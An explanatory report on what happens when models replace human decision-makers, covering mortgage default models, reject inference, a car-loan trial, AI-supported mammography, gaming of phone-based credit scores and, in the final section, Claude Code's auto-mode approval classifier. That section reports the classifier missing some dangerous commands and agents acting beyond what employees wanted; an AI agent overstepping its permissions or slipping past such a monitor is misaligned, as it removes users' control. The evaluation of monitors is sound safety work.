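Soft information should be most useful when a borrower provides little paperwork, so comparing borrowers by documentation provides a further check. Among loans issued in 2003 or later, the errors were larger for borrowers with limited or no documentation than for those with full documentation. For loans from 2001 and 2002, the errors did not differ significantly between the two groups.

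Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which repeats the method in a period when the theory predicts that the model will not fail. They used earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans issued in 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most of their loans. The average prediction error was close to zero and did not depend on the credit score or the loan-to-value ratio.

They considered two other reasons why borrowers with a given score might have become riskier. Securitisation gave lenders cheaper funds, which could have made riskier borrowers worth lending to. But lenders would have charged those borrowers more, which would have widened the range of rates at each score, and the range narrowed. Borrowers might also have learned to boost their scores temporarily before applying. Those scores should fall soon after the loan, but such falls were more common among borrowers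 with high scores, where the model's errors were smallest.

The data have two weaknesses. They do not show how much each lender sold, so the test compares years rather than lenders, and much else changed between those years. The database also contains only loans that lenders sold, even in the early period. If lenders were already passing their weaker loans to investors in the 1990s, the early records reflect less of the effect of screening, and the test may understate how much lending changed.

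### Falling house prices as a rival explanation

Many economists attribute the defaults mainly to falling house prices. When prices fall, a borrower may owe more than the house is worth and be unable to repay the loan by selling it. Palmer (2015), in *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis*, examines whether falling prices explain why subprime loans from 2006 and 2007 were about three times as likely to default within three years as those from 2003 and 2004. The later borrowers had less time to build up equity before prices fell.

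Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues ask in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008) why so many skilled analysts accepted such large exposure to subprime borrowers. Rajan and colleagues summarise the answer as being that analysts could have predicted how foreclosures would respond to a fall in house prices, but thought a fall unlikely. Foote, Gerardi and Willen likewise argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that borrowers and investors acted rationally given beliefs about house prices that proved far too optimistic. They doubt that the structure of the mortgage market explains those beliefs. On this view, a default model could have failed even if loan officers had gone on interviewing everyone.

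The timing suggests that house prices do not fully explain the model's errors. According to Rajan and colleagues, August 2007 was the first month in which the national house price index was lower than it had been 24 months earlier. Prices were therefore generally rising during the first two years of loans issued up to 2004, yet the model still underpredicted defaults on those loans. Giving the model the actual change in house prices over those two years barely changed its errors for these loans, and slightly increased them for loans from 2002 and 2003.

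House prices mattered much more for the last two years of loans:

| Average underprediction of the default rate, in percentage points | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted to all loans up to the previous year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model that also knows later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues conclude that about half of the refitted model's error remains after controlling for house prices. The share is 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006. The remaining error is only a third of the original model's error for 2005 and a quarter for 2006.

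None of these shares measures the effect of lost soft information. Refitting the model removes part of that effect, because the newer loans already reflect weaker screening. The remaining error may also include defaults caused by falling prices, because the control uses statewide average prices and the model was trained on loans made when prices were mostly rising, which provided little evidence of what happens when they fall.

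Falling house prices probably explain more of the defaults among 2006 loans than weaker screening does. The evidence that screening weakened comes mainly from the 2001–2004 loans, the narrowing range of interest rates and the larger prediction errors for borrowers with little documentation.

### Default models before and after the crisis

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a different objection in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a study of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Private securitisation, the kind that Rajan and colleagues studied, had collapsed by about 2008. If it had been the main cause of the failures, models fitted to later loans should have been more stable.

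They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every other year. In one version, they gave the model the actual changes in local house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. No lender could have had such accurate forecasts, but the predictions were often still far off:

| Loans used to fit the model | Loans it predicted | Error for home-purchase loans | Error for refinancing loans |
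|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | −12% | −32% |
| 2005 | 2015 | +109% | +86% |
| 2015 | 2005 | −74% | −55% |
| 2009 | 2015 | +42% | +52% |

A negative figure means that the model predicted too few defaults. The last row covers only loans issued after the collapse of private securitisation.

The coefficients also changed substantially. Among purchase loans issued in 2007, borrowers who made no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the house's value. Among loans issued in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points.

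Kiefer and Mayock repeated the test with random forests, which can learn complicated relationships that a logistic regression misses, but the predictions were usually worse. This makes it less likely that the failures came from using too simple a model. The tests used historical records, not the models lenders were using, so they show how such methods perform on later loans but not how any lender's decisions turned out.

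These results weaken the placebo test. Kiefer and Mayock's models were also fairly accurate when the economy was stable. A model fitted to 2012 purchase loans, without any information about later conditions, had errors between −20% and +5% for the next four years. The small errors for 1999 and 2000 could therefore reflect a steady economy as well as steady screening.

The later period also can't test how a model performs under unchanged lending, because lenders tightened their standards sharply after the crisis. Borrowers with a given score may therefore have become safer, which would make a model fitted to 2009 loans predict too many defaults in 2015. Kiefer and Mayock prefer to explain the failures by changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to later events such as price falls. Both changes could have contributed, and it is hard to separate them using loan records alone.

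The two studies also conflict on training data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse because it mixes loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that mixing data from good and bad economic times generally made logistic regressions more stable but did little for random forests. Such a mix may help a model predict defaults in the next recession, but it can't supply examples of unscreened borrowers if loan officers screened them in every year.

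### How the mortgage case resembles replacement

The historical policy here was lending by people who combined documents with their own enquiries. The records from 1997 to 2000 implicitly reflected the results of those enquiries, because the worst borrowers at each low score had never received a loan. Rules based on the score and the loan-to-value ratio then replaced much of the human screening, and default rates at the same scores rose. The invented bank's large payments looked safe for a similar reason.

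The default model used the interest rate as an input. In the early years, the rate partly reflected a loan officer's opinion of the borrower. Later, it increasingly duplicated information in the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The database column kept the same name and units but carried less information. Rajan and colleagues found that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

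This case only partly resembles an AI system replacing the human oversight that produced its training data. Lenders did not hand their decisions to the default model on a particular day. Investors and rating agencies used such models to value loans, while lenders changed their own practices over several years because they no longer bore most of the losses. A bank that replaced its loan officers with a model and kept the loans it made would have a stronger reason to notice rising defaults, but its model would still start with the same faulty estimate of how risky unscreened borrowers are.

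In the mortgage market, rating agencies were late to correct their default predictions. Rajan and colleagues compared their model's errors on pools of 2005 and 2006 loans with the cushion that protected the safest investors in each pool from losses. If rating agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, pools with larger errors should have had larger cushions, but the relationship was weak at best. The agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

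### Reject inference in consumer credit

Lenders that keep their loans still face the problem of selective labels. They try to address it with reject inference, a set of methods that fill in rejected applicants' missing outcomes with estimates.

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another fits a model to accepted applicants and labels a rejected applicant as a defaulter if the predicted risk exceeds a cut-off. In a third, called parcelling, the lender groups applicants into bands by predicted risk and assumes that rejected applicants are somewhat more likely to default than accepted applicants in the same band. For example, if 20% of accepted applicants in a band default, the lender might assume 30% for the rejected ones and randomly label that share as defaulters.

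Reweighting takes a different approach. It invents no outcomes but gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones.

Most of these methods assume that outcomes are "missing at random". Let a be 1 if the lender accepts an applicant, X the recorded facts, and y whether the applicant would default. The assumption is

P(a = 1 | X, y) = P(a = 1 | X).

In other words, once we know what is in the file, the lender's decision gives us no further information about the risk of default. An accepted applicant's outcome can then stand in for that of a rejected applicant with the same file.

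This assumption fails if loan officers use facts that are not in the file. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants because of a court judgment that the scoring model does not use. Parcelling can allow for such decisions only if the lender guesses correctly how much riskier the rejected applicants are. The Heckman method models the lender's decision and the borrower's outcome together and relies on assumptions about how the unrecorded influences on the two are related.

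The assumption is therefore weakest when a lender first replaces its loan officers, because the training data come from their decisions. If the model then makes every decision from recorded facts, later data satisfy the assumption. But full automation can worsen the lack of overlap if the model always rejects some kinds of applicant.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated human overrides by replacing a growing share of the model's accepted applicants with others chosen on a hidden characteristic. The Heckman method performed very badly without overrides and outperformed their own method only when overrides affected more than about a fifth of applications. They consider overrides this frequent unlikely at a highly automated lender but possible at some banks.

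### Loans granted without scoring

To know whether reject inference works, researchers need outcomes for people the lender would have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained them from Monedo, a company that made small online loans in Spain. Monedo had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, so this group represented everyone who applied. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months.

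Of the loans granted without scoring, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if the two samples are comparable, between 73% and 84% of the applicants it normally rejected would also have fallen behind. The scoring model was useful, but a substantial minority of them would have repaid.

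Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with different kinds of reject inference and tested them all on the unscored loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepts only the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants:

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
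| Label them by a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman method (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods made little difference, and one did serious harm. Bias-aware self-learning, developed by Kozodoi and colleagues, did best. It excludes rejected applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those so similar that they would add little. It then labels only the remaining applicants for whom a simple model predicts the outcome with high confidence. In a separate simulation, labelling between 3% and 9% of rejected applicants gave the best results. Labelling all of them made the training data more representative, but errors in the guessed labels outweighed the benefit.

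The best method recovered only about a quarter of the performance the simulated lender lost by learning from accepted applicants alone. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential.

They found a larger problem in evaluation. In the simulation, testing a model on accepted applicants suggested that about 1% of its future loans would go bad, but the actual share was about 21%. On the Monedo data, estimates of the AUROC from accepted applicants were typically wrong by 0.12.

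To correct this, they gave each rejected applicant a random outcome, with the probability of default set by an existing score. They then calculated the model's performance on all applicants, repeated the process many times and averaged the results. The typical error in the AUROC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. The method depends on having a reasonable score for rejected applicants, although in the simulation even a poor score was better than leaving them out.

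Monedo's approval process was fully automated, which suits the missing-at-random assumption. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a bank whose records reflect loan officers' judgement. The sample also comes from one company and one kind of loan, with far higher default rates than most lenders would accept.

### The cost of random acceptance

Granting some loans at random avoids the assumptions behind reject inference, because it produces real outcomes for every kind of applicant, but it costs money. The cost to Monedo can be roughly estimated using the assumptions with which Kozodoi and colleagues value their methods: an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Each additional default then costs about $220. The unscored loans defaulted 27 percentage points more often than normal ones, so they would have cost about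 $59 more each, or $117,000 in total. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the loan terms are based on American statistics.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that using better evaluation to choose what share of applicants to accept could raise a lender's return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with at most 2.1 cents from better training. If a random sample improved that choice enough to gain the full 5.7 cents, or about $21 per loan, the sample would pay for itself after about 5,500 further loans.

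A lender could reduce the cost by accepting only a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, as Stripe does with suspicious payments, and by keeping those loans small. But it would have to keep doing this, because Kiefer and Mayock's results suggest that a random sample from one year may do little to predict defaults a few years later. The calculation also leaves out the harm to borrowers, who may end up with debts they cannot repay and a damaged credit record.

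### Interest rates that change the risk of default

Accepting loan applicants at random shows whether they repay at the interest rate they were charged, but the outcome might have been different at another rate. A higher rate raises payments, which can push a borrower who is short of money into default. If a model sets higher rates for borrowers it predicts are riskier, those rates may therefore cause some of the defaults it predicts.

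Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers is 6% plus half the interest rate, and the lender charges the predicted default rate plus 4 percentage points. At an interest rate of 8%, 10% of the borrowers default. A model fitted to those loans predicts 10%, so the lender charges 14%, and defaults rise to 13%. After the model is retrained, the lender charges 17% and defaults reach 14.5%. With further retraining, the interest rate approaches 20% and the default rate approaches 16%. The model is then calibrated and performatively stable, but 10 of the 16 percentage points come from the interest rate.

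Researchers cannot measure the strength of this effect from ordinary loan records. In the 1997–2000 mortgages, borrowers with higher rates defaulted more often, but lenders had also charged more to people they considered risky. In their theory, Rajan and colleagues assume that the riskiest borrowers cannot repay above a certain rate even when their finances are good, but the paper's tests do not measure this direct effect.

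The finding that the interest rate became a worse predictor suggests that some of its earlier predictive power came from loan officers' judgement rather than the burden of the payments. The evidence is indirect, because rates also varied less among similar borrowers in the later years, which would usually make them less predictive anyway.

A lender could measure how interest rates affect default by randomly offering different rates to similar borrowers. Once a model sets every rate by a fixed formula, borrowers with the same recorded facts always pay the same rate, so the lender's own records no longer allow that comparison.

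## Randomised and field experiments on replacing human decisions

In 2013 a large American car-loan company began randomly assigning each application either to a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms, or to software that made those decisions alone. The software fully replaced the underwriters for its half of the applications. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared the resulting loans in *Rise of the Machines* and found that the software did better than the underwriters.

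### Car loans decided by people or by software

The company buys loans from car dealers. Once a customer has chosen a car, the dealer sends the credit application to several lenders, which bid different terms, and the dealer accepts one. Most of the borrowers were poor credit risks. They paid about 19% interest on average, and nearly a quarter of the loans ended in default.

Human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The software instead put facts such as credit score and income into an equation, which came from a regression that predicted default, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an online appendix. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans, split almost evenly between the two methods:

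| | Human underwriters | Software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% | +2.7 points |
| Loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% | −1.6 points |
| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% | +0.44 points |

In relative terms, profit was 10.2% higher and the default rate 6.8% lower. The software's loans defaulted less often even though they carried higher interest rates, which make payments harder to afford. The average loan was about $17,800, according to an early draft of the paper, *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), so the extra profit came to roughly $480 per loan.

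About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended in 2019. The researchers estimated future payments on these loans with a model fitted to more than 15 years of earlier loans. Human underwriters had approved those earlier loans, so the estimates might be inaccurate for borrowers the software chose. The rest needed no estimates and included about 19,000 loans whose original term had ended. Among those 19,000, the software's profit was 2.5 points higher and its default rate 1.7 points lower, so the main result does not depend on the forecasts.

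### Where the underwriters did worse

Underwriters and the software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by the typical error in default forecasts for that kind of loan. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if underwriters had useful soft information, since Rajan and colleagues had argued that such information matters most for borrowers with low credit scores.

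Pay may explain part of the gap. If a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more, which made the bid less likely to win. Human-approved loans bunched just below that limit, and they went to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. In a conference discussion that shares the paper's title, *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) reports that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Underwriters therefore gained something from every winning bid, including those priced too low for the risk.

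At the 125% limit, the software's profit was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters'. Its advantage in defaults took years to emerge. The gap in defaults at the limit exceeded the gap among nearby loans by 0.4 points after 12 months and 1.6 after 18, neither clearly different from chance. The difference then grew to 4.3 points after 24 months and 8.0 after 36.

Indarte asks whether the results for complex loans have the same cause, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. One proposed test is whether the underwriters beat the software at maximising their own pay. If they did, the lender might have closed some of the gap by changing the pay scheme. The experiment compares software with people working under these incentives, so it does not show how well those people would have judged risk under better ones.

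### Applications that never became loans

The company randomised applications, but Jansen and colleagues could compare only loans, which came from about 7% of the applications. People and software may have picked different borrowers, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have repaid. Indarte notes that data on those applicants would also have let the researchers check that the randomisation had worked.

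This matters less to the lender than to a researcher. The two methods produced similar numbers of loans, so higher profit per loan probably also meant higher total profit. The comparison is approximate because, according to the early draft, managers came to trust the software and sent it more than half of the applications near the end.

The software's loans may have defaulted less often because it judged risk better or because it simply accepted safer-looking people. When Jansen and colleagues compared loans with similar recorded facts about the borrower, the car and the terms, the gap in defaults grew from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points. If the underwriters had been making good use of unrecorded information, their loans should have defaulted less often than the software's loans to similar borrowers, but they defaulted more often.

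The lender presumably fitted its regression to its own earlier loans, all of which people had approved, so the software started with the same kind of filtered records as the invented bank's model. This seems to have done little harm, and two features of the setting may explain why. First, the underwriters did not interview borrowers and worked mostly from the application file, although dealers sometimes passed on extra details, so little information was lost when the software took over. Second, the underwriters did nothing after approval to prevent a default, whereas a fraud reviewer can stop a payment and a doctor can treat a patient. Indarte suggests that software might do worse in small-business lending, where lenders rely more on soft information.

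### Mammograms read with AI support

In Sweden, women aged 40 to 74 receive regular invitations to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), led by Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

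A single radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The trial tested only a partial replacement, because a threshold rule removed the second radiologist from most examinations, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and could disagree with the AI's marks. Clinical alerts, such as those for sepsis, replace even less, since clinicians still make every treatment decision. A randomised trial of alerts might therefore show a benefit that depends on clinicians dismissing false alarms.

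The final results appeared in January 2026, in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
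|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists, who are in short supply. Screening found more cancers without significantly increasing false alarms. These are strong results for a change that took a person out of most decisions. In early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

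Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include the cancers that the readers missed, and they tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents as 12% fewer. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% increase.

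The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. For example, 38 had grown beyond the smallest size category, compared with 48 in the standard group, and 75 were invasive, compared with 89. Gommers and colleagues report these counts without testing the differences statistically.

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% in the AI group. It increased mostly because screening found more cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI support found roughly 74 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

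Some of the additional cancers would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, so finding them early could help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is a problem known as over-detection. Lund University reports that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many fall into each group. The interval-cancer counts are also small enough that chance could be hiding a larger benefit.

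### Why a confirmed cancer depends on a recall

In a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue itself, but a woman has a biopsy only if someone recalls her after screening. Biopsy results are therefore selective labels, like a court's records of released defendants. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the standard group. For the other 98%, the screening record shows no cancer because nobody looked further.

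*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in Germany detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. A model trained only on biopsy results would learn to classify the women whose cancers were missed as healthy. If the model then decided whom to recall, the women whose cancers it missed would also be labelled healthy in the next training set.

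Interval cancers partly correct this, since a woman who finds a lump gets a diagnosis whatever her screening result was. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers in southern Sweden. Two experienced radiologists decided together whether each cancer had been missed, had shown only minimal signs or had not been visible. Developers could use such reviews to correct old labels, but they would have to wait up to two years for the cancers to appear and would still need radiologists to check the earlier mammograms.

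*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara, a commercial AI system for mammograms, correctly classifies most cancers found at screening but only about half of interval cancers. One reason is that some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier image. Another may be that software trained on cancers that radiologists recognised is best at finding similar ones.

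The same problem affects MASAI's detection rates, because the AI's marks influenced which women the radiologists recalled. The interval-cancer rate is a fairer comparison because, in both groups, doctors outside the screening programme's reading room found those cancers without needing a radiologist or the AI to flag them first.

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms independently. A high AI score sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the study could find cancers that both had missed. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would have found 4% more cancers than standard reading, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. Using AI as the only initial reader would have found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. Both methods met the study's criterion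 for being no worse than standard reading. But women were not randomised between methods, both radiologists read every examination, and people at the consensus meeting still judged the cases the AI had flagged.

### Changing phone habits to suit a scoring rule

Unlike women having mammograms, borrowers can often change the data used to score them. In Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender in 2018, lending apps estimate creditworthiness from how people use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how far people would change their phone use to suit such a scoring rule. They built an app that recorded the calls, texts and other activity of 1,557 participants in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

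The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything. The researchers used these weeks, together with a survey, to learn how ordinary phone use related to characteristics such as income.
2. In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. The responses showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
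3. In the final stage the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Some participants could see how the rule worked and others could not.

Participants responded strongly to the simple payments. Each additional cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while a cent for each person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Participants also differed in how easily they could game the app. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

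These differences between people are what damage the predictions. In the researchers' model, a person who knows the rule shifts a behaviour from its usual level x₀ to

x = x₀ + γβ/α,

where β is the weight the rule gives the behaviour, α is the cost of changing it and γ is the person's ability to game the rule. The change adds γβ²/α to the person's score. If everyone had the same γ, all scores would rise equally and the lender could subtract the increase.

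Suppose instead that α is 1, β is 2, and two people with the same income have γ of 1 and 3. Gaming adds 4 points to one score and 12 to the other, a difference of 8 points that has nothing to do with income. If the lender halves the weight to 1, gaming adds 1 point and 3 points, so that difference falls to 2, while the part of the score that reflects income only halves. A rule designed to account for gaming therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change and more on those that are hard to change. It predicts worse on the old data but better once people respond to the rule.

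Björkegren and colleagues estimated a robust rule for each characteristic and compared it with a standard one. Across the rules they tried, the robust ones classified people more accurately. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the predictive performance of the standard rules by an average of 23%, compared with about 8% for the robust ones. A later version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, also presents the method as stable when people know the full rule.

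The predictions were weak, however. Simple rules based on three behaviours explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in measured intelligence, though they explained about 62% of the variation in overall phone activity. For income, a lender would be comparing two poor predictors. Staff also encouraged gaming by discussing with participants how they might change their behaviour. The researchers did this to imitate what people would eventually learn by themselves, so the results are more informative about that later stage than about the first weeks after a handover.

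The same paper also simulates repeated retraining. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 while people behaved as usual and 3,961 once they gamed it. Retraining on all the data so far reduced the error to 626 after one round, 8.4 after two and about 2.0 after a thousand. When retrained on only the latest data, the rule alternated between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to fake. The robust rule had an error of 1.9 from the start. Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how standard methods can fail, and the robust rule had the advantage of using exact values for how hard each behaviour was to change. With wrong values, its error rose to 10.8, still far below the standard rule's 3,961.

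The app in the Kenya experiment did not replace a human decision-maker, so the experiment tests only one way replacement can fail, which is that other people change their behaviour. It does show that an institution can measure that change before a handover by paying some people to game parts of a rule.

### After the experiment ends

The car-loan experiment lasted more than six years, long enough to observe many defaults, but people kept handling about half of the applications throughout. If the lender had retrained its software on recent loans, the data would have included borrowers whom people had approved and the software might have refused. After full replacement, new data would no longer include such borrowers. Jansen and colleagues also treat the software as a single decision-maker for the whole period, so their results do not isolate the performance of any later version trained on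 loans the software had approved. MASAI followed women for two years after one round of screening, which left no time to train a new model on the AI group's records and test it in the next round.

Borrowers and dealers had little chance to adapt either, because they did not know about the experiment, according to the early draft of the car-loan study. That makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the response that Lucas was concerned about. A dealer who sends a lender hundreds of applications might eventually notice which details improve the bid, and the pattern would be easier to learn if software used the same equation for every application. Rival lenders could respond too, and Indarte asks whether competition would erode the extra profit if they all automated.

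Keeping human underwriters also matters when the economy changes. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders had not assigned these loans at random, but many automated a larger share of decisions above certain credit scores. Khoei therefore compared borrowers just above and just below those scores, who should have been similar in other respects.

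Before the pandemic, automatically approved loans and loans approved by people had similar default rates. This fits the randomised experiment, because the cut-offs were at fairly high scores, where Jansen and colleagues had also found little difference. After the pandemic began, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to the rate on loans that people had approved. Human underwriters had begun to approve smaller and shorter loans. Khoei thinks they also anticipated layoffs and discounted credit scores that were inflated by lenders letting borrowers postpone payments.

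This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment because it assumes that the two groups of loans would have followed the same path without the pandemic. Their similar trends beforehand support that assumption but cannot prove it. Lenders also charged more for automated loans during the pandemic, and the higher payments may have caused some of the defaults. However, a separate comparison of whole lenders also found that fully automated lenders did worse than those that also used people, especially with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores. In the randomised experiment, software had its clearest advantage with those same kinds of borrowers.

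Lenders that still had underwriters sent them a larger share of applications during the pandemic, but the increase was modest. The existing staff had little spare time, and hiring more was slow and expensive. A lender that had dismissed all its underwriters would have had to build a new team during the crisis.

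## AI reviewers and the loss of human skill and labels

The car lender in the randomised experiment could always compare its software's decisions with recent human ones. An organisation that hands all its reviewing to AI loses that comparison. It also stops getting new labels from its human reviewers, and their skill may fade.

A large handover of this kind took place in 2026 in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer.

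### Automated approvals in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code used to ask for the user's permission before it changed a file or ran a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the mode as a research preview that still carried some risk, and recommended using it in isolated environments.

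An engineering post from the same month, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the two stages of the check. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case and decides again. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the agent is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in one session, the decision goes back to the user.

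In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers use.

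The historical policy here was user approval, which was often lax. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To measure how well people were reviewing, Anthropic needed commands it already knew were dangerous.

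### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

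| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 110 dangerous commands would have passed instead of 116, so keeping these testers as a second check would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

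The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and knew less about what a command might destroy. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the result provides little evidence about actions that are harmful only in context, which a project's owner is best placed to recognise. The comparison also did not count harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

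In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions planted in web pages and files.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions. Two equally safe modes could produce the same figures. If, out of every 10,000 sessions in each mode, 10 caused such harm, and the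 safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, including all 10 harmful ones in each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

### Tests with less obvious dangers

The engineering post from March reports a higher miss rate. The classifier allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

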